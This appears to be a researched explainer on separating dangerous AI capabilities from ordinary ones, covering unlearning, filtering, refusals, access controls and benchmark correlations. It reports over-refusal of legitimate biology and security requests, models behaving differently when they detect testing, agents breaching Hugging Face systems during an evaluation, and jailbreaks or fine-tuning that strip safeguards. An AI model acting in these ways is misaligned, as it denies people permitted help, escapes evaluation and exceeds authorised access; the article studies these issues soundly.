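# Can AI developers separate catastrophic-risk capabilities from ordinary ones in general-purpose models?

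## What separating dangerous from ordinary capabilities would require

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text and can do useful work in almost any subject. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a research post from Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives the example of virology. A model that knows the subject well can help a researcher create a vaccine, but could also help someone design a deadly pathogen. Knowledge that can be used for good or harm in this way is called dual-use. Safety rules for frontier models, the most capable ones, tend to target a few such abilities and leave the rest of the model alone. These rules assume that developers can remove or restrict a model's help with pathogens while keeping its help with vaccines, which raises the questions of whether developers can do that and whether anyone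 could tell if they had.

Catastrophic-risk capabilities, meaning those that could materially help cause mass casualties or very large-scale damage, are a much narrower category than dual-use capabilities. Most biology falls well short of that threshold. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a progression from predicting a protein's structure, through designing a working protein and writing a whole genome, to producing a viable organism with hazardous properties. A model may manage the earlier steps and fail at the later ones, which leaves some room to draw a line between ordinary and dangerous capabilities.

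How far dangerous capabilities can be separated from ordinary ones depends on entanglement, the degree to which they rest on the same knowledge and skills. The same review describes researchers who took a generative model for drug discovery, which searched for molecules of low toxicity, and reversed its objective. Within hours it had listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, including known agents. The same ability to distinguish toxic molecules from safe ones served both purposes. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) lists similar pairs in other fields: checking security patches and automating attacks on unknown software flaws, or modelling civilian reactors and working on weapons physics. According to *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), hazardous and benign material in virology and chemical synthesis share vocabulary, concepts and causal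 structure, so a list of forbidden keywords cannot separate them. Both papers state the overlap as a premise for their proposed remedies, which does not establish how large it is. One statistical sign of overlap would be a strong general capability factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the difference between models across many benchmarks (standard tests), including those for hazardous capabilities.

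### Where a developer can draw the line

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make these systems. A developer first collects and cleans a vast amount of text and other material. In pretraining, the developer trains the model on billions or trillions of examples, gradually adjusting its weights, the numerical strengths of the connections in its network. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model its broad knowledge. In post-training, the developer shapes this knowledge by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on chosen examples, and by rewarding it for desirable answers. Finally, the developer combines the model with other software, such as a chat interface and filters for harmful content, releases the result to users and monitors how they use it.

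A line can go in at each of these points.

At the data stage, separation means filtering dangerous material out of the text that the model learns from. Governments could help by restricting the material at its source. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) argues for restricting a narrow subset of newly created pathogen data while keeping other biological data open by default.

A developer can try unlearning, which changes a trained model's weights to make it lose chosen knowledge. Gradient routing works during training by letting the chosen material change only a designated part of the model, which the developer can later remove.

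Developers restrict how models behave by training them to refuse certain requests. They also add classifiers, separate systems that screen requests, outputs or a model's internal activity for dangerous use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the large developers, concedes that current safety training changes a model's surface behaviour but not its underlying capability.

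A developer can also restrict dangerous capabilities to certain users. It can verify who a user is and give a vaccine laboratory answers that it withholds from the public.

The last place to draw a line is the company policy or statute that names the capabilities of concern and the level at which they begin to matter. Every other line depends on this one, since nobody can filter data or train a classifier without a description of what to catch. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the developers' own frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

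Filtering training data can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, but it yields one model with fixed abilities. A developer who wants one version for biosecurity laboratories and another for everyone else has to train twice, which Anthropic considers prohibitively expensive for frontier models. Filtering may also fail because a model can combine harmless pieces into something harmful; the Frontier Model Forum gives the example of general chemistry combined with unrelated optimisation techniques. Refusals and classifiers, which are applied later, are easy to adjust for different users but leave the knowledge in place for anyone who gets past them. Members of the Forum have relied more on these later measures than on unlearning, mainly because they can implement and assess them more reliably.

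### Knowledge, skill, willingness and access

A sentence such as "the model cannot help with bioweapons" may mean several things. The model may lack the relevant facts, or it may have them but lack the skill to use them, for instance to work out why an experiment has failed. It may have both the facts and the skill but refuse to help, or help only users whom the developer has approved. Only a lack of facts or skill is a limit on capability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) draws a related distinction between what a system can do and its propensity to do it, and treats the two as separate things to assess.

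Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, separately measured twelve commercial models' hazardous knowledge in chemistry and biology, their resistance to attack, and how usable their harmful content was once they complied. They tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions and resistance with an automated attacker that persisted over several turns of conversation. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance, and models that resisted well did not give less usable answers when they gave in. Correlations between the three measures ranged from about 0.33 to 0.56, too weak for one score to stand in for another. Over 41 months of releases, knowledge rose within every family of models, while resistance rose only in some. Twelve models is a small sample, and the automated judge's scores were roughly 20 points (out of 100) above those of three human experts, so the results are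 useful for ranking models but are weak evidence of how dangerous they are in absolute terms.

A second study, *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), was done mostly by researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of dangerous biology requests in May 2026 and 73.5% on 2 July. Almost all the July refusals came from the programming interface around the model, which had produced none in May. The researchers attribute the rise to safeguards that Google changed after release. Refusals can rise this much without the model forgetting any biology, so the increase is no reason to think that it had.

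The relevant measure for public safety is uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools they already have. A model could contain a lot of knowledge but give little uplift if that knowledge is already in textbooks or if the hard part is the laboratory work.

### The three domains and their thresholds

Developers concentrate on three domains, though they define them slightly differently: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack, and automated AI research. The Frontier Model Forum groups nuclear and radiological weapons with chemical and biological ones, and describes the third domain as advanced autonomous behaviour. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories", which The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists as biology and chemistry, cybersecurity,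 and AI self-improvement. OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological risks in a separate group that, according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, does not yet meet the criteria for tracking.

Within a domain, the developer defines a capability threshold in advance, which is the level of ability at which it has said stronger safeguards are needed. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. According to the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the April 2025 version requires security controls for a model that reaches High in biology or chemistry, and also safeguards against misuse if OpenAI releases the model to outside users. That version did not yet specify the responses to Critical.

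Which capabilities count as dangerous depends on how a threshold is worded. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the first threshold for chemical and biological weapons covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them with serious potential for catastrophe. A higher threshold covers models that could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to create a novel weapon with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The threshold for AI research requires either that a model be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that the pace of AI progress double, plausibly because of automation.

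These thresholds describe what people or companies could accomplish in the world, not test scores, and Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed one. It is also hard to say what a developer would remove to keep a model below the AI-research threshold, which describes ordinary programming and experimental work carried far enough. In virology, a developer can at least look for particular facts about particular pathogens.

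### Selectivity, robustness and verification

Any proposed separation has to pass three tests.

Selectivity is how little ordinary ability a model loses when a developer removes or blocks a dangerous capability. Removal experiments measure it with a forget set, which contains material the model should not know, and a retain set, which contains material it should still know. A good method makes the model worse on the forget set without making it worse on the retain set. For filtering, researchers often express the effect on the forget set as a compute slowdown, which is how many times more training compute the filtered model uses than an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss (prediction error) on that set. A slowdown of 100 means that the filtered model predicts the forget set only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a hundredth of the compute. Many experiments also use a proxy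 domain, a harmless subject that stands in for a dangerous one, such as medicine. Anthropic, for example, used a niche programming language to represent specialised dual-use code. Success on a proxy carries over only if the harmless subject is about as entangled with related subjects as the dangerous one is, which is rarely easy to check.

Robustness is how well a removal or block holds against someone who tries to undo it. Attackers may rephrase a request or split it into innocent-looking steps, which is known as jailbreaking. If they can fine-tune the model, they may be able to reverse its safety training, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a few dozen harmful examples have sometimes been enough. Attackers may also paste the missing knowledge into the conversation, which defeats even a perfect filter if the model can still use what it reads.

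Developers would need a way to verify that the separation worked. Testers can show that a dangerous capability is present by getting a dangerous answer out of the model, but if they fail, they may not have tried hard enough. The field therefore puts weight on elicitation, which means trying to bring out the most a model can do during testing. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* judges that current tests are in general not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Developers already act on this kind of doubt. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a new model.

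Developers usually present their evidence in a system card, a report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. A safety case is a more demanding document that argues, step by step and with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Outsiders can challenge each step.

### Two ways for a boundary to fail

A boundary between dangerous and ordinary capabilities can fail by allowing dangerous requests or by blocking ordinary ones. The BioTIER study measured both errors in 52 models. Fifteen specialists wrote 398 biology requests that a model should refuse when they come from the general public and 144 that it should answer. The table gives the results for the two models at the extremes of refusal, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek's V3.1.

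| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous request** | Correct. Sonnet 4.6: 96.4%; DeepSeek-V3.1: 5.6% | Missed danger. Sonnet 4.6: 3.6%; DeepSeek-V3.1: 94.4% |
| **Ordinary request** | Ordinary use blocked. Sonnet 4.6: 23.7%; DeepSeek-V3.1: about 2% or less | Correct. Sonnet 4.6: 76.3%; DeepSeek-V3.1: about 98% or more |

Marshall and colleagues deliberately filled much of the ordinary set with harmless questions about risky topics, and the mistaken refusals cluster there, so the results don't show that Claude turns away a quarter of all biologists. The trade-off between refusing ordinary requests and answering dangerous ones isn't fixed either. When Gemini's refusals of dangerous requests rose by 28 points, its answers to ordinary ones changed by no more than about two points.

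The errors also differ in severity and frequency. Missing one dangerous request could in principle contribute to a catastrophe, whereas blocking an ordinary one usually just delays a student or a doctor. But ordinary requests vastly outnumber dangerous ones. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous and a classifier wrongly stops one ordinary request in 1,000, it will stop about a hundred ordinary requests for every dangerous one it catches.

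In some cases, the right answer also depends on who is asking. Of the 398 requests in the dangerous set, 149 concern dual-use research, such as general methods of engineering viruses, that Marshall and colleagues would make available to verified scientists. A single rule for all users would either refuse those scientists or give the same help to unverified users.

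## Arguments that separation is impossible, and the replies

Some critics argue that no method can separate dangerous capabilities from ordinary ones. They give three reasons: dangerous projects consist mostly of ordinary work, attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing, and a model that reasons well can work out things it wasn't taught. Each argument has a reply, and the replies are more convincing in biology than in cybersecurity or AI research.

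### Dangerous projects made of ordinary steps

The decomposition argument has two premises: a catastrophic project is a long series of tasks, and almost all of those tasks also occur in legitimate work. If both are true, a model that is useful for the legitimate work will also help with most of the dangerous project, and a developer could prevent this only by making the model useless for both.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a version of this argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, 2024). Their simplest example is a phishing email, which reads like any other work email with an urgent deadline and a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model writing the email has no access to. In biology, they say, most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would concern synthetic biology in general. To be sure that a model couldn't help, a developer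 would have to make it refuse all bioengineering requests.

Records of real misuse include requests for ordinary technical help. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Some of its examples are routine tasks that any web developer might want help with, such as automating tasks in a web browser, fixing text-encoding problems in a file-sharing program and setting up routing rules for a web application. The examples show what attackers asked for, but not which answers made a difference to an attack.

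The main reply is that some steps are much harder than others. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models a biological attack as a chain of independent steps, all of which must succeed, and finds that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on what attackers can achieve. Rodriguez and colleagues also look for such bottlenecks. For instance, discovering a previously unknown software flaw can take months of expert research, which has limited complex attacks to well-resourced groups. If the bottleneck requires knowledge that few other people need, a developer can withhold help with that step without changing the rest of the model.

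The effect of a model's help with ordinary steps depends on how hard the bottleneck is. Suppose a project has five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If a model raises the chance to 90% at four ordinary steps but doesn't help with the fifth, the chance of completing the project rises to 0.9⁴ × 0.5, or about 33%. If the fifth step instead has only a 1% chance of success, the same help raises the chance of completing the project from about 0.06% to 0.7%.

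| Chance at the fifth step | Success without the model | Success with help on the four ordinary steps | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1% | 32.8% | 29.7 percentage points |
| 1% | 0.06% | 0.66% | 0.6 percentage points |

In both cases the model makes success about ten times as likely, but the added risk differs by a factor of 50. Even the smaller increase matters if the outcome is a pandemic, since it would mean about six more successes per thousand attempts.

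The same arithmetic shows how much a selective block reduces the chance of success. If the model could also raise the hard step from 1% to 50%, refusing help with that step alone would keep overall success at 0.7% instead of 33%. If all five steps started at 50% and the model could raise each to 90%, refusing help with one of them would only reduce overall success from 59% to 33%.

In practice, the steps are rarely independent. A person skilled enough for one laboratory procedure is more likely to manage the next, so multiplying average success rates understates a skilled person's chance of completing every step. Attackers can also try again. Someone who can make fifty independent attempts at a step with a 1% success rate has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. A hard step therefore gives much less protection if failed attempts are quick, cheap and unlikely to attract attention.

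There may also be no single bottleneck to guard. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic. He identifies three barriers: finding a pathogen that would spread, obtaining materials without attracting notice, and doing the laboratory work. Many of the experts he interviewed said that no single barrier stops every attempt, and that removing one would not guarantee success. They compared the barriers to layers of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places.

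Righetti estimates the risk if AI lowered two of the barriers together, by enabling an extra 10% of people with science degrees to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza and by helping them plan an attack. Without new safeguards, he estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to about 1%. His 90% range for the second figure is 0.15% to 13%, so the data leave it very uncertain.

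This weakens the bottleneck reply but does not refute it. A developer would have to find several hard steps and withhold help with each. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the barriers to biological attacks are hard to identify, and that knowing whether AI is lowering them is even harder.

### The same request from attackers and defenders

The intent argument applies even to a single step. Its premises are that the same answer can serve attack or defence, and that the text of a request may not reveal which the user intends. When it doesn't, any rule based only on the text must treat attacker and defender alike, and will be wrong about one of them. A more intelligent model would not solve this, because the information it needs isn't in the text.

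Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use*, an analysis of refusal policy by an AI security company, applies this to cybersecurity. A question about exploiting a heap overflow, a type of memory error, might come from a researcher or a state-backed hacking group. Researchers and hackers also use the same standard tools for inspecting networks. Because users can also misstate their purpose or split a harmful task into smaller requests, Irregular concludes that practically any policy will refuse some legitimate requests and allow some harmful ones.

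A model that wrongly refuses to help defenders during an attack can do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models refused to help with critical parts of Hugging Face's response. The company switched to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

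Saebo and colleagues also tested whether models could distinguish safer requests from riskier ones. They took 430 known vulnerabilities and made three requests about each: explain the flaw, write a proof of concept that demonstrates it, and write a working exploit. They counted explanations as safe and exploits as risky. Proofs of concept fall in between, so three security experts scored each one from 1 to 4, with higher scores for those that needed less work to turn into an attack. The researchers counted scores of 1 and 2 as safe.

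The scores reflect a real difference in danger. When the researchers gave a DeepSeek model proofs of concept with a score of 4 and asked it to build exploits, it succeeded in 26 of 27 cases, compared with 15 without them. With proofs of concept that scored 3, successes rose only from 14 to 17 out of 24. But pairs of experts gave a request the same score only 52.5% of the time, though they agreed on whether it was safe or risky 82.4% of the time.

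Current safeguards distinguished poorly between safe and risky requests. Five of the seven closed models, which users can reach only through a company's service, refused every risky request but also 28% to 62% of the safe ones. These five refused every proof of concept, including 157 that the experts had classed as safe. The other two closed models were little better at telling safer proofs of concept from riskier ones, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.8, refused the safer ones more often (93.0% against 75.8%). The three open-weight models rarely refused anything. Filters and other provider-level controls, rather than the models themselves, produced 99.5% of the closed models' refusals, so these results reflect how companies have set their filters more than how well a filter could work.

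The usual reply to the intent argument is that a developer can consider who the user is and what else they have done, as well as the text. Users' claims about themselves are poor evidence, however. In a smaller test with five models, Saebo and colleagues added claims that the user was, for example, on a security team or doing a lab assignment. Three models' behavior hardly changed. Claude Opus 5.5 answered fewer safe requests, and GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer risky ones.

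Verified identity is better evidence than a typed claim because it is harder to fake. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 1,000 people asking a question is an attacker, and that 90% of defenders but only 1% of attackers can pass an identity check. Among those who pass, about one in 90,000 is an attacker. Among those who type a claim that attackers can make as easily as defenders, the share is still one in 1,000. Real figures would depend on how easily attackers could steal or borrow an identity.

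Irregular proposes to use several such signals together. A provider could answer freely up to roughly the level of an undergraduate degree, since that material is easy to find elsewhere, and require verification for more advanced techniques, since expert knowledge is relevant to fewer people and most of them work for known organisations. The provider could also consider a user's history, or be stricter about recently disclosed flaws that remain unpatched on many systems. As a middle option between answering freely and refusing, it could answer but monitor the account. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI Snake Oil that analysts who review hundreds of queries from one account have far more evidence than a model judging a single query.

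This reply would control who can access a capability instead of removing it from the model. When an attacker and a defender need the same answer, removing the knowledge denies it to both, and only access controls can treat them differently. Developers lose that option once they publish a model's weights because, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes, they can monitor and revoke access only in a deployment they still control. Other answers have so few legitimate uses that the user's intent hardly matters, and blocking those inside the model can still make sense. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, defends this case-by-case view.

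### Working out what nobody taught

The inference argument is that a model can recover dangerous knowledge after a developer removes it. This argument rests on the premises that a useful general-purpose model has to reason well and that the remaining training data often implies what the developer took out.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether models can do this. In one of its five tasks, the researchers fine-tuned a model on distances between an unnamed city and named cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and use that fact to answer further questions, without writing out any reasoning. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models learning complex structures. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o used facts it had learned about fictional chatbots to infer which one had written a piece of text. It managed this only for some behaviours, and the smaller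 GPT-4o mini showed no sign of it. Both studies used models that are now old, and current models may be better at this if the ability grows with scale.

Models that write out their reasoning before answering can also use that reasoning to recover deleted knowledge. *REDaCT* (2026) therefore defines unlearning in these models as removing the information from both the reasoning and the final answer. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tests for recovery through simple logical deductions. If a model retains "A implies B" and "B implies C", deleting "A implies C" achieves little, because the model can deduce it again.

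The inference argument is strongest for deduction of this kind, but much of what makes a laboratory procedure work doesn't follow from general principles. Righetti notes that published protocols may omit details or be scattered across several papers, that researchers often have to adjust them by trial and error, and that some techniques take manual practice. A model might narrow the search by inferring ten plausible reasons why an experiment failed, but someone still has to test them, and each test takes time and materials.

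Researchers disagree about how much protection this gives. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites laboratory studies in which a lack of hands-on knowledge remained a substantial barrier, and a later analysis according to which the barrier is overstated. It also describes a related weakness in ESM3, a specialised protein model whose developers had removed hazardous sequences from the training data. When testers supplied part of a known hazardous protein's sequence or structure, ESM3 could often reconstruct the rest. The testers' hints contributed to these reconstructions, so this is not inference from general knowledge alone. But a user who already has part of a protein's sequence or structure may not need a model that was trained on the rest.

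### How the three domains compare

Separation is most promising in biology. Some of the dangerous knowledge is so specialised that few legitimate users would miss it, and those who do need it mostly work for institutions that a developer can check. Anyone trying to work it out by guessing would also have to test their guesses in expensive physical experiments. None of this applies to general laboratory skills, which vaccine researchers and attackers both need.

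Cyberattacks draw on ordinary programming skills. Programmers and attackers both have to understand how a flaw works, and their work diverges only late in the process, when the attacker turns the flaw into a working exploit. A model can also run its code, see why it failed and try again within minutes, so a step that usually fails is a weaker barrier than it would be in a laboratory. These skills have many legitimate users, and many of them work outside any institution that could vouch for them. A model can also gain these skills without specialised training. Anthropic reports that the hacking skill of its Claude Mythos Preview emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning.

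Automated AI research is even closer to ordinary engineering, with no obvious body of dangerous facts to remove. Checking users' identities doesn't help much either, since the user most able to speed up AI progress is the developer itself. The difficulty of choosing which experiments are worth running, or of getting enough chips, may limit progress. Restricting chips would constrain what people can do with the model, but it wouldn't separate dangerous capabilities from ordinary ones within it.

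A rule that uses only the text of a request can't sort identical requests by purpose. That follows from logic alone, but the rest of the dispute is empirical. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, for example, claims that harmless and hazardous requests share much of their representation in a model's earlier layers and diverge mainly in the deeper ones. If so, developers might be able to intervene where they diverge, which experiments on trained models can test. Benchmark scores can indicate whether dangerous abilities rise with general ability. Training experiments can measure how much a model recovers of what its developer left out. Trials with people can test whether a hard step stays hard for someone with a capable model.

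## Statistical studies of how capabilities rise together

If dangerous abilities are entangled with ordinary ones, a model that does well on ordinary tests should usually do well on tests of dangerous abilities too. Researchers can check this without training any models, because developers and outside testers publish many benchmark scores. Scores do rise together, even across very different subjects. The cause is harder to identify, because a shared underlying ability and a shared release schedule can produce similar patterns in the scores.

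### How researchers find a general capability factor

The analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly two benchmarks rank the models. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. When no models tie, the formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If one benchmark ranks five models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 0.8.

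Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated the correlation between models' scores on every pair in a set of benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Epoch's write-up is inconsistent about these figures, since it gives the number of benchmarks as both 17 and 15, and one paragraph swaps the 0.79 and the 0.68. Some pairs had as few as five models in common, so the individual correlations are rough.

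A correlation of 0.73 means that two rankings share about 53% of their variance, which is the square of the correlation. The shared variance is about 62% for benchmarks in the same category and 46% for benchmarks in different ones, so a model's rank in mathematics predicts its rank in coding nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test. The 47% that two typical benchmarks do not share includes measurement error as well as real differences in ability, so it isn't an estimate of how much a developer could separate.

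Principal component analysis uses all the benchmarks together. The researcher usually rescales each benchmark to the same average and spread, then finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. This first component is the usual estimate of the general capability factor. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variance as possible. A component's eigenvalue measures the variance it captures, and dividing the eigenvalue by the number of benchmarks gives its share of the total. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed 19 models on five benchmarks and found a first eigenvalue of 4.50, or 90% of the variance.

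In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explains only about half the variance. Epoch's table was much wider and had many gaps, which Epoch filled with estimates from similar models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applies a related method to 156 models and ten benchmarks and reports a share of 75%. The share depends on which models and tests are included, but in all three analyses one dimension explains far more of the variance than any other.

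Epoch AI also combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates how hard each benchmark is by using models that were tested on several of them, and gives models higher scores for doing better on harder benchmarks. This puts models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. Individual benchmarks have a median correlation of 0.90 with the index, partly because the index is built from them.

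Comparing models released years apart inflates all these figures. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time-horizon tests, whose results cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any benchmark will rank those two models the same way. This effect can produce a strong correlation between two abilities that are unrelated among models of the same generation. Suppose scores on tests of two such abilities each have a standard deviation of 10 points within a generation, and half the models belong to a newer generation that averages 33 points higher on both tests. The ordinary correlation across all the models is then about 0.73.

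### One ability, or many that developers improve together

After the general factor, Epoch AI found one more component that was borderline significant when compared with random data. It weights tests of computer use and other long practical tasks positively, and tests of vision and the hardest mathematics problems negatively. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

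Epoch discusses two explanations of the general factor, which it calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep explanation, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the contingent explanation, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look about the same under either explanation.

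If the deep explanation is right, a developer can keep a model bad at designing pathogens only by keeping it bad at biology, and perhaps at much else. If the contingent explanation is right, the developer may only have to skip the work that would have made the model good at designing pathogens.

Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and runs code over many steps, and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. But the component is weak, Epoch doesn't put much weight on it, and the Claude models that define it date from 2024 and 2025. Epoch suggests that a better test would be to find an unusual benchmark that nobody has trained for and see whether scores on it still follow the general factor. Outsiders would have difficulty doing this because they don't know what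 developers have trained for.

### Multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge

None of this involves dangerous abilities directly. The standard test of hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). According to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), a consortium of more than twenty universities, consultants and companies created it. It has 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry, plus a set on cybersecurity. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%. The consortium also intended it for testing unlearning methods.

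*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) had already found a link between WMDP scores and general ability. The paper used the first principal component of results on twelve ordinary benchmarks as a capabilities score, calculated separately for 27 base models and 26 chat models. This score captured 78.3% of the variance for the base models and 70.8% for the chat models. The paper then correlated it with a range of safety benchmarks, reversing scales where necessary so that a higher number always meant a safer model.

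Their main target was safety research that merely tracks general progress. For example, MT-Bench, which measures how well a model's answers satisfy people, had a 78.7% correlation with capability. That is higher than the average correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks (67.5%), so a developer could improve its MT-Bench score just by training a bigger model. Safety scores on WMDP, the weaponisation benchmark, fell as models became more capable. WMDP counts wrong answers as safe, so the more capable models knew more of the hazardous material. Jin and colleagues' finding that hazardous knowledge rose in commercial models is consistent with this.

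Ren and colleagues scored models ranging from the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B to Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B. A strong relationship is expected across such a wide range. In more recent results, which compare more similar models, the relationship is much less consistent.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares four open-weight models on WMDP and on more practical tests. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about how to fix problems in virology experiments. In BioLP-Bench, a model has to find the mistake in a laboratory protocol that would make an experiment fail. Cybench consists of 40 hacking challenges that a model has to solve with working tools. All figures in the table are percentages.

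| Model | WMDP biology | Virology test | BioLP-Bench | WMDP cyber | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4 | 27.3 | 15.9 | 70.5 | 17.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3 | 40.7 | 25.0 | 61.4 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2 | 25.7 | 12.5 | 69.0 | 25.0 |
| Code World Model | 78.1 | 23.8 | 17.7 | 63.6 | 25.0 |

Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b score almost the same on WMDP biology, but gpt-oss-120b does considerably better on both practical biology tests. The 95% intervals overlap slightly on the virology test but not on BioLP-Bench. In cybersecurity, Llama 4 Maverick has the best WMDP score of the four models but solves the fewest Cybench challenges (seven), while gpt-oss-120b has the worst WMDP score but solves the most (eleven). That difference in solved challenges is small, and four models are far too few to estimate a correlation. Still, the comparison is a reason not to treat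 a WMDP score as a measure of what a model can do.

There are good reasons for the mismatch. WMDP tests facts, and *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of data filtering, points out that real biological risk may also depend on other abilities, such as using tools and interpreting images. The study also describes the biology questions as "known to be gameable", meaning that a model can get some of them right without the knowledge they are supposed to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that scores can be too high if similar questions were in the training data, and that a good written score may not predict success in a laboratory. The questions also leave out anything too sensitive to publish, so they test knowledge related to the dangerous material rather than the material itself.

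### Why some capable models score low

A low WMDP score can often be explained by a model's size or specialisation, rather than by a developer's success in keeping hazardous knowledge out of a capable model. Code World Model scored lowest on biology and chemistry of the four models Meta tested, but it is relatively small and built for programming. *SciTrust 2.0* (2025) found the lowest scores in two specialised science models, Darwin1.5-7B and FORGE, and suggested that they had less potential for misuse. OpenAI's general-purpose o4-mini scored highest. Galactica-120B, a much larger science model than Darwin, came third, so being built for science evidently doesn't determine how much hazardous knowledge a model has.

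Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for two models that scored about the same in advanced biology but almost 16 points apart on hazardous chemistry questions. Beam, an open-weight model with about 500 billion parameters (weights), scored 37.9% on the biology test, and GLM-5.3 scored 37.5%. On WMDP chemistry, Beam scored 62.4% and GLM-5.3 scored 78.2%, a difference that model size can't explain. Chemistry scores across all the models compared ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%.

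Beam scored low on chemistry but not on dangerous biology. It came eighth of thirteen on both tests of general biology, but tied for third on the virology test and came first on one about human pathogens, where only a point separated the top five. If general ability alone determined the scores, Beam would rank about the same on all of these tests. Deliberate removal doesn't seem to explain the low chemistry score either, since Reflection AI describes training-data filters for individual harms as future work.

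The scoring may be part of the explanation. Reflection AI gave the models each chemistry question with its four options, then counted as the answer whichever letter from A to D the model gave the highest probability of coming next. This prevents models from reasoning at length before they answer, which models like Beam rely on for much of their performance. The older Llama 4 Maverick got 76.5% on the same questions, but the two results aren't comparable because Meta let models write answers of up to 65,536 tokens (word fragments). Refusals can also lower a score, but they were rare in Meta's tests, where gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions and the other models refused none.

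### A separate index for cyberattack

Cybersecurity has enough practical benchmarks for an index that doesn't depend on multiple-choice questions. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen of them, using a modified version of the method behind Epoch's general index. Most measure exploit development, which means turning a known software flaw into a working attack. ExploitGym, for example, gives a model descriptions of 898 real flaws and checks whether it can exploit them to run code of its choice. Others place a model in a simulated network and measure how far it gets. Only one of the benchmarks is purely about defence.

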